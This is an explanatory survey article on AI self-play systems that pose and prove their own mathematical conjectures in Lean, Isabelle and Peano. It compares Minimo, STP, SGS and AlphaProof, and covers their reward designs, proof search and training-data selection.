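# Self-play systems that pose and prove their own mathematical problems

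## Formal proof, practice problems and intrinsic rewards

A self-play system for mathematics is an AI system that makes up mathematical statements, tries to prove them, and trains on the results. One part, the conjecturer, writes statements that the system has not yet proved, many of which are false. Another part, the prover, looks for proofs, which separate software checks. The conjecturer and prover are usually language models, and often they are one model in two roles. The conjecturer earns a reward when its statement is provable but hard for the prover or, in some designs, when practice on the statement improves the prover.

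### What a proof assistant checks

Mathematicians mostly write proofs in prose and symbols, and other mathematicians read them to decide whether the argument holds. A formal statement expresses the same sort of claim in a programming language with exact rules. A proof assistant is software that checks mechanically whether a proposed proof proves such a statement. The two that matter most here are Lean and Isabelle. According to *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, the Lean textbook, every inference and every step of a calculation needs a justification from earlier definitions and theorems, "all the way down to basic axioms and rules".

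A very short example comes from LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems*:

```
theorem one_plus_one : 1 + 1 = 2 := rfl
```

In words, the theorem `one_plus_one` states that one plus one equals two, and its proof is reflexivity, meaning that both sides compute to the same value. The statement is between the colon and the `:=` sign, and the proof follows `:=`. In a self-play system, the conjecturer writes the statement and the prover has to supply the proof, which runs to many lines for any interesting theorem.

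Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, roughly as 7 is an object of the type "whole number". A small program called the kernel checks a proof by checking that the object has the right type. The university course notes *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* stress that only the kernel has to be correct. The kernel checks a proof the same way whether a person or a language model wrote it.

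Automatic checking makes self-training workable. A model that trained on its own unchecked arguments would learn its errors along with its valid reasoning, but here a wrong proof fails the check and never enters the training data. In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) compared this to a game, where software can also determine whether a sequence of moves succeeded. In *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the natural-language benchmarks of the time stuck to problems with numerical answers because written arguments were much harder to grade.

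When a search for a proof fails, though, the conjecture may be false or just too hard to prove, and the failed attempts do not settle which. A correct proof, meanwhile, does not guarantee that the formal statement was worth proving or that it means what somebody intended. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) drew 5,000 problems from a collection that software had translated into Lean. They removed about a third, leaving 3,323, because a language model judged that translation errors had made those problems impossible to prove.

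### Expert iteration, and why it stalls

The simplest way to turn checked proofs into a better prover is expert iteration, which needs formal statements but not their proofs. The model attempts every statement, the proof assistant checks the attempts, and the model trains on the successful ones, then repeats the process. Polu and colleagues ran this on about 25,000 theorems from mathlib, Lean's main library. In each round, they fine-tuned the original base model again on all the proofs found so far. After eight rounds, the share of held-out library theorems that the model proved in a single attempt had risen from 56.3% to 62.6%. This was much better than using the same amount of computing to search longer with an unchanged model.

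The model has trouble learning from statements it almost never proves. A statement's pass rate is the share of the prover's attempts that yield a correct proof. A few dozen attempts give the model several proofs to learn from if the pass rate is one in eight, but almost certainly none if it is one in a million. Without any proofs to learn from, the model is no better placed in the next round.

Even large training runs leave most problems unsolved. *InternLM2.5-StepProver* (2024) describes more than 20,000 CPU days of expert iteration on Lean-Workbook-Plus, a large set of Lean problems. By the end, the system had proved or disproved 17.0% of them, compared with the 9.5% proved when the set was released. Dong and Ma (2025), in *STP*, measured how rarely attempts at the unsolved problems succeed. They took a prover that could already solve about 11.4% of a similar problem set and had it make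 2.5 million attempts at the rest. Isabelle, another proof assistant, accepted 131 of them, about one in 19,000.

Dong and Ma also argue that a model is unlikely to learn college-level techniques from high-school problems, however long it trains, so the difficulty of the collection limits what it can learn. They argue for this limit without measuring it, and it may be somewhat flexible. In the mathlib experiment, training on library theorems eventually helped with competition problems too, which are quite different in kind. But that doesn't show that a prover can progress to a harder level, and it's hard to see where it would learn harder techniques if nothing in its training required them.

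A chess program that plays against itself always has an opponent of about its own strength, but a prover in this position has a list of statements, and if one is too hard, nothing in the set-up produces an easier one to try first. Polu and colleagues recognised this problem in 2022 and concluded that self-play helps in games mainly by providing a curriculum, meaning a sequence of problems to train on, without anyone having to design it. To give the prover a curriculum, they supplied extra statements of varied difficulty, some from a generator program and some collected by hand. When the difficulty varied enough, expert iteration progressed from the easy ones to harder ones by itself. The obvious next step was to have a model write the statements.

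### The loop

Details differ a good deal from system to system, but one round goes roughly like this:

1. The conjecturer writes a batch of formal statements. It may start from bare axioms, from a theorem that already has a proof (a seed theorem), or from one of the human-written problems that the system is meant to solve in the end (a target problem).
2. The system discards any text that is not a well-formed statement.
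3. The prover makes several attempts at each conjecture, and in most designs at the target problems as well.
4. The proof assistant checks every attempt, which gives each conjecture a pass rate.
5. The prover trains on proofs that passed the check.
6. The conjecturer trains to write more statements like the ones that earned it a high reward, and the next round begins.

Take away the conjecturer and what remains is expert iteration.

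If the prover gets eight attempts at each conjecture, as in the experiments of Bailey and colleagues, it learns little from conjectures it proves every time and gets no proofs to train on from those it never proves. The useful conjectures lie in between, and most rewards for the conjecturer favour the harder ones, where perhaps one or two attempts succeed.

The gain in usable proofs is large. At least 47% of the conjectures in Dong and Ma's training ended up with a proof. This figure counts conjectures, while the 131 successes above are out of individual attempts, so the two aren't directly comparable. But even if each proved conjecture yielded only one correct proof in 64 attempts, the number made per conjecture in their main Lean run, about 0.7% of attempts would succeed, which is still over a hundred times the rate on the leftover problems. A conjecturer could reach 100% by writing only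 trivial statements, so a high success rate shows that the prover has something to train on, but not whether the training is worth much.

### What chess settles and mathematics leaves open

Programs for checkers, backgammon and Go learned by playing against copies of themselves. Poesia and colleagues accept, up to a point, the comparison between mathematics and such games, with axioms as the rules. Chess has a fixed starting position, and its rules determine who has won. Theorem proving is similar once somebody has written down a statement, which serves as the starting position, and a correct proof is a win. But the rules of mathematics don't determine which statement to work on, so the players have to supply one.

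Provability alone is no guide to whether a theorem is interesting. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026) give a deliberately silly example in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*. If we join theorems in pairs with the word "and", then join the results in pairs, and so on, *k* theorems produce about *k*², then *k*⁴, then *k*⁸. Starting with ten, five rounds produce about 10³² new theorems, all true and easy to prove, but none of interest to mathematicians.

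So the conjecturer needs a reward that does not come from the rules of the game, and here the designers borrowed from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. Researchers there distinguish extrinsic from intrinsic rewards. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the difference with two students: one does his mathematics homework because he finds it interesting, and his classmate does it for the grade. In a program, an extrinsic reward measures success at a task that somebody has set from outside, such as the score in a video game. An intrinsic reward depends on the learner's own state or progress. Many systems add the two, with a weight on each:

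*r* = α *r*<sub>int</sub> + β *r*<sub>ext</sub>

The prover's reward is extrinsic in the sense that it depends only on whether a proof passes the check, regardless of who wrote it or when. The conjecturer's reward depends on the prover's current ability. An untrained prover might prove "one plus one equals two" on one attempt in eight, which would earn the conjecturer a high reward. After a few rounds of training, the prover might succeed every time, and the same statement would earn nothing. "Intrinsic motivation" is a technical label for a number computed in this way, and the label by itself does not establish that a system finds anything interesting.

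### Precursors

Programs that pose mathematical questions are much older than programs that learn to answer their own. Lenat (1976), in his Stanford thesis *AM*, described a program that began with 115 simple concepts from set theory and about 250 rules of thumb for exploring them. It kept a list of possible tasks and always carried out the one with the highest priority. AM arrived at the natural numbers, multiplication and primes, and it conjectured that every number has a unique factorization into primes. Its only aim was to work on whatever its rules rated most interesting, with no list of theorems to find and no way to win or lose. But AM "was not designed to prove anything", so it had no proofs with which to correct those ratings, and it got worse as it moved away from its starting concepts. Lenat attributed this decline to AM's trouble producing new rules of thumb to suit its new concepts,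 since good rules come mostly from hindsight.

In *Designing Game of Theorems*, Nagashima (2019) argued that a prover trained on a hundred known theorems plus Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) will learn to prove the hundred and then stop improving, because no small improvement brings it closer to proving Goldbach. He proposed a contest instead, in which two variants of a prover each attack the hard problem and collect the smaller goals they prove on the way. Each then tries to prove the other's collection, and mutated copies of the winner go on to the next round. The paper is a two-page design with no experiments, but it describes quite accurately how training stalls, and it already treats conjecturing and proving as one problem.

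The working machinery came from simulated mazes and grids. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, split one agent into two, Alice and Bob. Alice does something in the environment, and Bob then has to repeat it or undo it. If Alice takes time *t*<sub>A</sub> and Bob takes *t*<sub>B</sub>, Bob's reward is −γ*t*<sub>B</sub> and Alice's is

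γ max(0, *t*<sub>B</sub> − *t*<sub>A</sub>)

where γ is just a scaling factor. Alice gains when Bob is slow and loses by being slow herself, so her best policy is to find the simplest task that Bob can't yet do. As Bob improves, the tasks get harder. This is asymmetric self-play: the two sides have different jobs, unlike two copies of a chess program. The adversary has to learn for it to work. In a toy corridor, an Alice who moved at random helped at first and then held Bob back, because she never set him a long walk.

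*Learning with AMIGo* (Campero, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2020) replaced Alice with a teacher that only names a goal, a square on a grid that the student has to reach or change. The teacher receives a reward if the student succeeds after at least *t*\* steps, and a penalty if the student succeeds sooner or never does. After ten successes in a row that each take at least *t*\* steps, *t*\* goes up by one. The student also received reward for the real task, and the combination solved some grid puzzles on which the rival methods made no progress.

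Alice has carried out her task before she sets it, which in the simplest environments guarantees that Bob can do it too, while the teacher can ask for something impossible. A conjecturer is in the teacher's position because it writes statements it has not proved, so some will be false or impossibly hard to prove. Poesia and colleagues name AMIGo as the nearest relative of their system, but note that a grid has a limited number of squares while the supply of conjectures is unlimited.

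Minimo (2024) starts with a randomly initialized model and the axioms of a small domain such as arithmetic, and learns to conjecture and prove together. STP, the "Self-play Theorem Prover" of Dong and Ma, applied this loop in Lean and Isabelle, starting with a model already trained on human proofs. It proved 28.5% of a problem set on which expert iteration had proved 13.2%. SGS, or Self-Guided Self-Play, by Bailey and colleagues, ties each conjecture to an unsolved target problem and adds a third role, a guide that scores how relevant and clean the conjecture is. *CompassPlay* (2026) tests other rewards for the conjecturer on the same 3,323 target problems.

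All these systems leave a record of the problems they chose to practise on, but it is unclear whether those choices show intention. When a conjecturer writes an easier version of a problem that the prover later solves, it could have planned the easier version as a step towards the harder one. The choice could also result from many rounds in which reward favoured some kinds of statement over others.

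*Intrinsic Rewards for Maintenance, Approach, Avoidance, and Achievement Goal Types* describes intrinsic motivation as a signal that can drive a learner to acquire a skill that has no immediate use but may be useful later. A conjecturer whose reward rises with the quality of the prover's practice seems to fit that description closely, since good practice improves what the prover can do later. Does such a system value its future capability, or does it only produce statements that score well under a formula its designers chose to promote that capability?

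## How the systems propose a statement

The statements a conjecturer can propose depend on what it is able to write and on what its designers put in the prompt. Minimo starts from axioms alone, STP from a seed theorem, and SGS from an unsolved target. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for competition mathematics, starts making up problems only when a particular problem is too hard for it.

Every system poses a problem by writing one formal statement, which takes less work than posing a problem in other fields. Bailey and colleagues point out that a conjecturer for robot control would have to supply a goal, a simulated environment and a way of scoring attempts. In Lean, the statement is the goal, and the proof assistant scores the attempts.

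### From axioms alone

A language model writes one token (a short piece of text such as a word, symbol or bracket) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and draws one. If its weights are random, the draws are nearly random too, and the model writes gibberish. A self-play loop can't start from such a model because there would be nothing to prove.

Poesia and colleagues solved this by restricting the model's choices, a technique from earlier work on generating computer code. Before each token, a separate program works out which tokens could lead to a valid statement, and the model chooses only among those. The program has to be sound, meaning that every finished text is a valid statement. It should also be complete, meaning that the model can reach every valid statement, since it could never learn to pose one that the program blocked.

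Minimo can feasibly propose statements because its proof environment, Peano, uses a tiny language. Expressions take only six forms: the built-in word `type`, the built-in word `prop` (the type of all propositions), a name, a function applied to an argument, a function definition, and a function type, which is written in square brackets. As in Lean, a proof is an object whose type is the statement it proves. A conjecture is an expression of type `prop`, and the program can use the types to determine which pieces fit where.

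Suppose these names are available:

```
nat  : type
z    : nat
succ : [nat -> nat]
eq   : [nat -> nat -> prop]
```

So there is a type of natural numbers, `z` (zero) is one of them, `succ` turns a number into the next one, and `eq` takes two numbers and gives the proposition that they are equal. Poesia and colleagues use the first three as their own illustration, and equality gives the model something to assert. If we treat each name and bracket as one token, a conjecture could come about like this:

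| Text so far | What has to come next | Allowed tokens | Model draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | a proposition | `(` or `[` | `(` |
| `(` | a function that gives a proposition | `eq` | `eq` |
| `(eq` | a number | `z` or `(` | `(` |
| `(eq (` | a function that gives a number | `succ` | `succ` |
| `(eq (succ` | a number | `z` or `(` | `z` |
| `(eq (succ z` | the end of `succ`, which takes one number | `)` | `)` |
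| `(eq (succ z)` | a number | `z` or `(` | `z` |
| `(eq (succ z) z` | the end of `eq`, which takes two numbers | `)` | `)` |

The finished text, `(eq (succ z) z)`, means 1 = 0, which is well formed but false. The model had more than one option at only four of the eight steps, and it could not have written something like `(eq nat z)`, which would compare a type with zero.

If the model starts with the square bracket, it writes a general statement. Peano uses function types for both "for all" and "if … then". The model first has to write a parameter, such as `n : nat`, and can then use the name `n` in the rest of the statement. It can produce `[(n : nat) -> (eq n n)]`, for example, which means that every number equals itself. A parameter can also be a proposition, which then acts as an assumption. For example, `[(n : nat) -> (eq n z) -> (eq (succ n) (succ z))]` means that if *n* is 0, the number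 after *n* is 1.

The rules determine what may come next, but they don't guarantee that the text ever ends. A model that kept drawing the round bracket would write the successor of the successor of the successor, and so on forever. A deeper problem arises with a function that takes a number together with a proof that the number is not zero. To fill the second slot, the model would have to write a proof, and no algorithm can decide in every case whether one exists. Poesia and colleagues stop each attempt at 150 tokens and discard it if it is unfinished, which loses fewer than 10% of the attempts.

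An untrained model can therefore write valid statements from its first batch of 200. But the prover proved only about 10 to 20% of the conjectures in the initial batches, partly because a random equation is usually false. Training changes the model's token probabilities but not the rules. The conjecturer's prompt also includes a difficulty label. Once the model has trained on statements labelled by how hard their proofs were, the system can prompt it for a hard one.

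The vocabulary is also fixed, which is probably the tightest limit. Minimo never adds a new definition or a proved theorem to its list of names. Lenat's AM could form the concept of a prime number and then make conjectures about primes, but Minimo would have to write out the definition every time, within 150 tokens. Poesia and colleagues count the fixed library as one of two crucial limitations. The other is that Peano lists every possible proof step at each point, which can become prohibitively slow when the library is large. This rules out simply moving the method to a library the size of mathlib.

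### From a theorem already proved

Dong and Ma dropped the token-by-token rules. Their model has seen a lot of Lean before self-play begins, so they rely on it to write valid statements by itself, and the system discards the failures. Such a model does need to be pointed at a topic, though, and the prompt does this with three pieces of text: a seed theorem, its proof, and a lemma that the proof uses. (A lemma is a theorem that mainly serves to prove others. Lean makes no real distinction between the two.)

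In one of their sample prompts, the lemma says that a square is never negative. The seed says that if *a*, *b* and *c* are non-negative and add up to 1, then

*a*² + *b*² + *c*² ≤ 1/4 + *a*³ + *b*³ + *c*³

and its proof applies the lemma to *a* − 1/2 and the other two differences. The output is a new claim about three positive numbers that add up to 1:

*a*³/(*ab*) + *b*³/(*bc*) + *c*³/(*ca*) ≥ 1 − *a*² − *b*² − *c*²

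This statement keeps the seed's setting but changes the inequality. It is easier than it looks because the left side simplifies to *a*²/*b* + *b*²/*c* + *c*²/*a*, which is always at least 1, well above the claimed bound.

No textbook explained how to get from one theorem to the next conjecture, so Dong and Ma extracted training examples from the order of theorems in proof libraries. A file in mathlib usually covers one fairly self-contained subject. They looked for files in which a lemma is followed by a theorem X and later a theorem Y, and the proofs of both theorems use the lemma. They trained the model to produce the statement of Y from a prompt containing the lemma, X and the proof of X. For the Isabelle version, they did the same with Isabelle's libraries.

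From this, the model learns roughly how human authors move from a tool and one result obtained with it to another result later in the file. The prompt format also labels X as the easy theorem and Y as the hard one. Later theorems in a file probably tend to be harder or more general, but the procedure doesn't check this.

In self-play the format stays the same and the seeds change. They now come from a collection called LeanWorkbook, about 89,000 Lean statements translated from problems in ordinary language, and only from the part of it that already has proofs. The system prepares the prompts as follows:

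1. It goes through the proofs found so far and lists the lemmas that each one uses.
2. For about half of the proofs, chosen at random, it adds a dummy lemma that just says `True`. A prompt with the dummy leaves the model free to go in any direction.
3. Every combination of a theorem, its proof and one lemma becomes a candidate prompt.
4. If a lemma turns up in too many prompts, the system deletes some at random. The limit is a tenth of the number of proofs it started from.
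5. Where several prompts share both theorem and lemma, because the theorem has several proofs, it keeps one.

Without the fourth step, a few lemmas would dominate, especially the one about squares, because the collection contains so many inequalities. After the model writes its conjectures, the system keeps a random selection, at most as many as there are unproved problems left in the collection, so the prover makes no more attempts at conjectures than at human-written problems. In the Isabelle runs, the system also discards conjectures that merely restate the seed. The Lean run produced 3.6 million conjectures over 48 rounds.

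A conjecture can count towards the conjecturer's training only if the prover used the lemma from the prompt to prove it. This stops the conjecturer from generating statements unrelated to the lemma.

The weakness of this method is that the prompt contains only solved problems, so the model gets a technique that works but none of the problems that the practice is supposed to help with. Dong and Ma correct for this only after the conjectures have been generated, by giving more weight to those that resemble unproved problems. A lemma that no successful proof has used so far also can't appear in a prompt, even if some problem can't be solved without it. With the dummy lemma, the model may still produce a suitable statement, but nothing steers it towards one.

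### From a problem still unsolved

Bailey and colleagues, including Dong and Ma, reversed the prompt in SGS. It contains an unsolved target and asks for a related statement that is simpler to prove. Each round, the system generates one new conjecture for each unsolved target and none for solved ones, so it produces fewer practice problems as the prover improves.

For a target about the side lengths of a triangle, the conjecturer at round 195 wrote a version that assumes the sides come in a certain order of size. This simplification is sensible because the prover has to make such an assumption in each case when proving the original by cases. A proof of the easier version therefore covers part of the original.

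Bailey and colleagues used DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained so heavily on Lean proofs that it followed other instructions poorly. The system could extract a statement from only 51.5% of the model's first answers, but training the conjecturer raised this share. Minimo's random network, constrained by type rules, wasted far fewer attempts, although it wrote in a much smaller language.

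SGS gives the conjecturer the target without a technique, which is the reverse of STP. The target has no proof to show the conjecturer, which must infer from the statement alone what kind of practice would help. It may simplify away the part that made the target hard, or write something with the same symbols that calls for different ideas. SGS uses its guide to give irrelevant conjectures lower scores. Providing the target seems to matter. When Bailey and colleagues removed both the target and the guide, self-play did no better on the targets than reinforcement learning without a conjecturer.

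In SGS, people wrote the instruction to produce a simpler statement related to the target. A model that follows instructions would therefore produce easier versions of the target whether or not it represents a route from them to the harder statement, so these stepping stones are little evidence of planning. It would be stronger evidence if the conjecturer chose simplifications that suit this particular prover, beyond what the prompt and the reward for difficulty would produce anyway.

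### From one problem, while trying to solve it

AlphaProof does most of its training without a conjecturer. According to the survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026), a translation model turned about a million problems in ordinary language into 80 million Lean statements, or about 80 per problem on average, and the prover trained on those. A mistranslated problem is still a new problem to practise on, so the translation model does a little of what a conjecturer would do.

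For the hardest problems, AlphaProof has a second stage that *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) calls test-time reinforcement learning. Test time is when a trained model works on the problems it is meant to solve. Its weights normally stay fixed then, but AlphaProof's prover keeps learning. A language model writes variants of the problem, and the prover works on them and trains on every proof that passes the check, until it can prove the original. Hubert and colleagues report millions of variants. In SGS, a target gets one conjecture per round, so it has had at most 200 after 200 rounds.

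Rute (2024), writing on the Lean community's chat forum, passed on some examples of variants from a podcast interview with Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind. The system might try the statement for only even numbers, rational numbers, or numbers below some limit. This is a second-hand summary of a high-level interview, so it gives only a rough idea of the variants. Some variants of this kind will be false even if the original statement is true, but AlphaProof also tries to disprove statements, and it can learn from a disproof that passes the check.

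The best-known result comes from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly six-problem contest for school students. People translated the problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest in the contest, which only five contestants solved. A companion system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Their combined score was 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal, and no AI system had reached medal level before.

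Solving the Olympiad problems took a lot of computing. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that the systems solved one problem within minutes and needed up to three days for the others, whereas students get two sessions of four and a half hours. The announcement also confirms that the prover trained on variants of the contest problems during the contest. But it had also trained on millions of other problems in the preceding weeks, so the score alone doesn't show how much the variants helped.

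AlphaProof's conjecturer, which Bailey and colleagues describe as a fixed model from Google's Gemini family, doesn't learn, so it writes the same sort of variants whether or not the earlier ones helped. With enough variants, some are likely to be useful, and a system that can generate millions may not need to choose them very well. When Bailey and colleagues froze the conjecturer in SGS, which generates far fewer conjectures per target, the system solved fewer problems than with a conjecturer that learns, but more than with none.

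This also makes AlphaProof a useful comparison for the question of intention. If a fixed model can write variants that lead a prover to a solution, then a conjecturer can write helpful practice problems without ever being rewarded for the prover's progress.

### How much human mathematics each method inherits

Human mathematics enters these systems through the models' earlier training data, the conjecturer's prompt, and the problems the system is supposed to solve.

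| System | Training beforehand | In the conjecturer's prompt | Human problems to solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimo | none | a difficulty label, with axioms supplying the vocabulary | none in training |
| STP (Lean) | a model already trained to write Lean proofs, then examples from mathlib | a solved problem, its proof and a lemma | about 89,000, plus two smaller sets |
| SGS | a model already trained at large scale on Lean proofs | an unsolved problem | 3,323 |
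| AlphaProof | prover: 300 billion tokens, 300,000 example proof steps, 80 million translated statements; conjecturer: a Gemini model | the problem at hand | one at a time |

Even Minimo relies on some human mathematics, since people chose its type theory and axioms, and choosing good axioms is itself a mathematical achievement. But its training includes no human theorems, so any pattern in its conjectures must come from the axioms, the rules for writing statements or the training loop. This makes Minimo the clearest case for studying what self-play does by itself. It is also the least capable of the four systems, though its conjecturer may not be the reason, since the systems differ enormously in model size and computing power.

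With STP it is much harder to tell where a good conjecture came from. Suppose the model takes a fact about one particular number and generalizes it to all numbers. Self-play may have taught it to do that by rewarding such conjectures, or it may have learned to do so from mathlib's files, which contain many generalizations and which it trained on before self-play began. To separate the two explanations, we would have to compare its conjectures from the same seeds before and after self-play. A Gemini model has presumably also been trained on a great deal of mathematics in ordinary prose, including advice on how to simplify a problem when stuck.

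Target problems also bring in human judgement, though less obviously. The targets in SGS come mostly from a collection of problems ranging from grade school to undergraduate level. The people who set those problems have largely decided which parts of mathematics deserve attention, so a conjecturer that writes simpler versions of them doesn't have to work this out. Olympiad problems give AlphaProof the same kind of guidance, while Minimo has none.

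## How proof attempts become training data

The conjecturer writes a batch of statements, and the prover's attempts to prove them supply training data. Minimo builds proofs one step at a time, which lets it learn even from failed searches. STP's model writes whole proofs and trains only on those that pass the check.

### Step-by-step search in Minimo

The steps Peano lists at each point in a proof are either forward or backward. Forward steps add something to what the prover already has, such as a new fact that follows from two old ones. Backward steps change the goal. Induction, for example, replaces a goal about all numbers with one about zero and one about getting from each number to the next.

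The possible sequences of proof steps form a tree that soon becomes too large to explore in full. Minimo explores part of it with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. The search extends the tree one position at a time, mostly along the branches that look best so far. A learned policy and a learned value function guide the search. The policy gives a probability to each possible next step, and the value function estimates whether a position will lead to a proof.

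Both estimates come from the same small language model that writes the conjectures. To get the policy, Poesia and colleagues give the model a description of the current position and compute how likely it is to continue with each of the listed steps. For the value, they compare the probabilities of 1 and 0 as the next token. An untrained model rates all steps about equally, so the first searches have almost no guidance. Each search gets 1,000 expansions of the tree.

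After a successful search, the policy trains on the steps of the proof. The value function trains on positions from the branch that completed the proof, labelled 1, and on a random selection of other positions, labelled 0. Some of the 0 labels are probably wrong, since a position can lead to a proof that the search never reached.

### Learning from failed searches

Minimo proves only 10 to 20% of its first 200 conjectures. That yields 20 to 40 proofs, averaging two or three steps each, which is very little to train on. But Minimo usually proves many other statements during a failed search. Hindsight relabelling, a technique from reinforcement learning, treats one of these statements as if it had been the goal from the start.

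Poesia and colleagues give the example of the false conjecture 2 + 1 = 0. Two of Minimo's axioms for addition say that *n* + 0 = *n*, and that adding the successor of *m* to *n* gives the successor of *n* + *m*. With these, the process could go as follows:

1. The search takes 2 + 1 = 0 as its goal.
2. Forward steps show that 2 + 1 is the successor of 2 + 0, that 2 + 0 = 2, and therefore that 2 + 1 = 3. The search never reaches the original goal and runs out of expansions.
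3. The system goes through the finished tree and picks out positions where a forward step has just proved something, such as 2 + 1 = 3. From there it follows the path back until it meets a backward step, because the search had a different goal before that point.
4. It replaces the goal on this path with 2 + 1 = 3, which turns the path into a successful proof.
5. It deletes any steps that the proof doesn't need. It also discards statements it has seen before, since searches rediscover facts like 0 = 0 extremely often.
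6. The prover trains on the remaining steps. The system also labels the statement by how hard its proof is for the current policy, and the conjecturer trains on the labelled statement as an example of something true.

A single search can yield hundreds of new true statements in this way.

Poesia and colleagues tested the effect of hindsight relabelling by training Minimo with and without it in propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory. Each run had five rounds of 200 conjectures and was repeated with three random seeds. With relabelling, the conjectures that the prover proved stayed fairly challenging for it as it improved. Without relabelling, they became easy in all three domains and stayed easy. A weaker prover would find the same conjectures harder, so a weak prover can't explain this result.

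In arithmetic, the share of conjectures proved rose sharply without relabelling, but most of these conjectures just added pointless assumptions to a trivial conclusion such as 0 = 0. Poesia and colleagues attribute this collapse to a lack of data, since the only feedback the conjecturer got on most of its early conjectures was that the search had timed out. The experiment removed relabelling from the prover and the conjecturer at once, so it doesn't show which needed it more.

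Earlier evidence suggests that hindsight helps the prover even without a conjecturer. Aygün, Orseau and colleagues (2021), in *Proving Theorems using Incremental Learning and Hindsight Experience Replay*, trained provers on 1,116 human-written conjectures. Their system proved 949 with hindsight and 753 without. The difference came mostly from areas where the untrained prover rarely succeeded. In one area with 143 conjectures, the untrained prover proved 6, training on successful proofs alone raised this to 8, and hindsight raised it to 86. In another area, the system proved all 164 conjectures with or without hindsight.

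Hindsight can even replace the conjecturer. The system in *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (Ota, Osa and Harada, 2026) starts from three axioms of propositional logic and one rule of inference, and makes attempts of at most seven steps. Whenever an attempt reaches a theorem, the system trains on the steps that led there and stores the theorem as a possible future goal. No model writes statements, and every goal is already known to be provable. The system also periodically selects general theorems that it has trouble proving again and lets later proofs use each one as a single step. It found tens of thousands of theorems and made 38 of them usable in this way, so its library grows, unlike Minimo's.

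Dong and Ma doubt that hindsight can lead to harder mathematics. They argue that statements recovered from failed attempts are most likely easier than the problems the system was attempting, so the difficulty of the original collection still limits the prover. This seems right for a prover with a fixed list of problems. The argument is weaker for Minimo, which has no such list and uses the recovered statements to teach its conjecturer what true statements look like. It is also weaker when proofs can build on stored theorems, since a seven-step proof can then stand for a much longer one. So far, both systems have worked only in small domains.

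### Whole proofs in STP

Lean and Isabelle allow infinitely many possible next steps, so a prover can't rate a complete list of them as Minimo does. STP's model reads a statement and writes an entire proof of up to 1,024 tokens, with no feedback along the way. It makes 32 independent attempts at each conjecture and at each unproved human-written problem. The attempts differ because the model draws its tokens at random. Writing proofs took about three quarters of the computing time on the AI chips, and training took less than a quarter.

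Dong and Ma keep a correct proof for training only if the statement's pass rate is below one half, because they consider the other proofs trivial. They also remove exact duplicates. The prover then trains on a replay buffer that holds the selected proofs from the last three rounds.

Some proofs in the buffer count for more than others. In the Lean runs, the weight of a proof comes to roughly

*γ*<sup>*L*</sup> *β*<sup>*T*</sup> / *n*

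where *L* is the length of the proof, *T* is the time Lean takes to check it, and *n* is the number of correct proofs found for the same statement. Dividing by *n* stops statements with many proofs from dominating. Both *γ* and *β* are slightly below 1, so short proofs and quickly checked ones get more weight. With the published value of *γ*, a proof of length 1,000 counts about 40% as much as one of length 100. Dong and Ma prefer short proofs because they are simpler. Their reason for the time penalty was practical: without it, Lean took twice as long to check the proofs as the model took to write them, which held up the training.

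With a buffer of only three rounds, the model can forget techniques it learned earlier. Dong and Ma therefore periodically retrain the base model on all the correct proofs found so far, then empty the buffer and resume self-play with the retrained model. To avoid carrying over any instability from the constantly changing training data, they also train the final model from the base model, using at most 16 proofs per statement and only statements with a pass rate of at most one quarter.

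The way the prover trains also affects the conjecturer. Bailey and colleagues tried CISPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same problem, and found that the prover's attempts soon became nearly identical. The prover then either proved a statement every time or never proved it. The conjecturer gets no reward for either kind of statement, so it stopped learning, and self-play solved no more targets in the long run than CISPO without a conjecturer. Training on the correct proofs of statements with a pass rate of at most one half, which is close to Dong and Ma's rule, was simpler and worked much better.

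Provers trained without self-play can also lose variety. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Goedel-Prover-V2*, noticed that late in training their model succeeded more often with a single attempt but less often with 32 attempts. They countered this by averaging the trained model's weights with those of the model it started from.

### Why the system's own problems give more to learn from

The case for adding a conjecturer rests largely on the Isabelle checkpoint that made 32 attempts at each of about 79,000 unproved human-written statements. Only 131 of the 2.5 million attempts succeeded, which left more than 99.8% of the statements without a proof. Dong and Ma report that training on so few proofs has almost no effect on the model.

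The prover proved at least 47% of the conjectures the system generated, so most of its usable training data comes from those conjectures.

The conjecturer has to keep learning to keep producing problems suitable for training. When Bailey and colleagues froze it, the number of suitable problems fell over time because the prover mastered the kinds of problem the conjecturer could write.

More training data doesn't always lead to more progress. Bailey and colleagues also ran SGS without the guide that scores conjectures for relevance and clarity. The conjecturer then produced far more problems that the prover could learn from, yet the prover solved fewer targets, an estimated 65.5% in the long run against 67.1% with the guide. The difference is small, but the version without the guide should have been clearly ahead if the amount of training data were what mattered.

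### What a failed attempt can mean

All 32 attempts at a statement can fail because the statement is false or too difficult, but they can also fail by chance. A prover with a 5% chance of success on each attempt will fail all 32 about one time in five. With only eight attempts, as in SGS, it will fail every time in about two cases out of three. A correct proof can also fail because it takes too long to check. Dong and Ma allow 200 seconds per proof in Lean.

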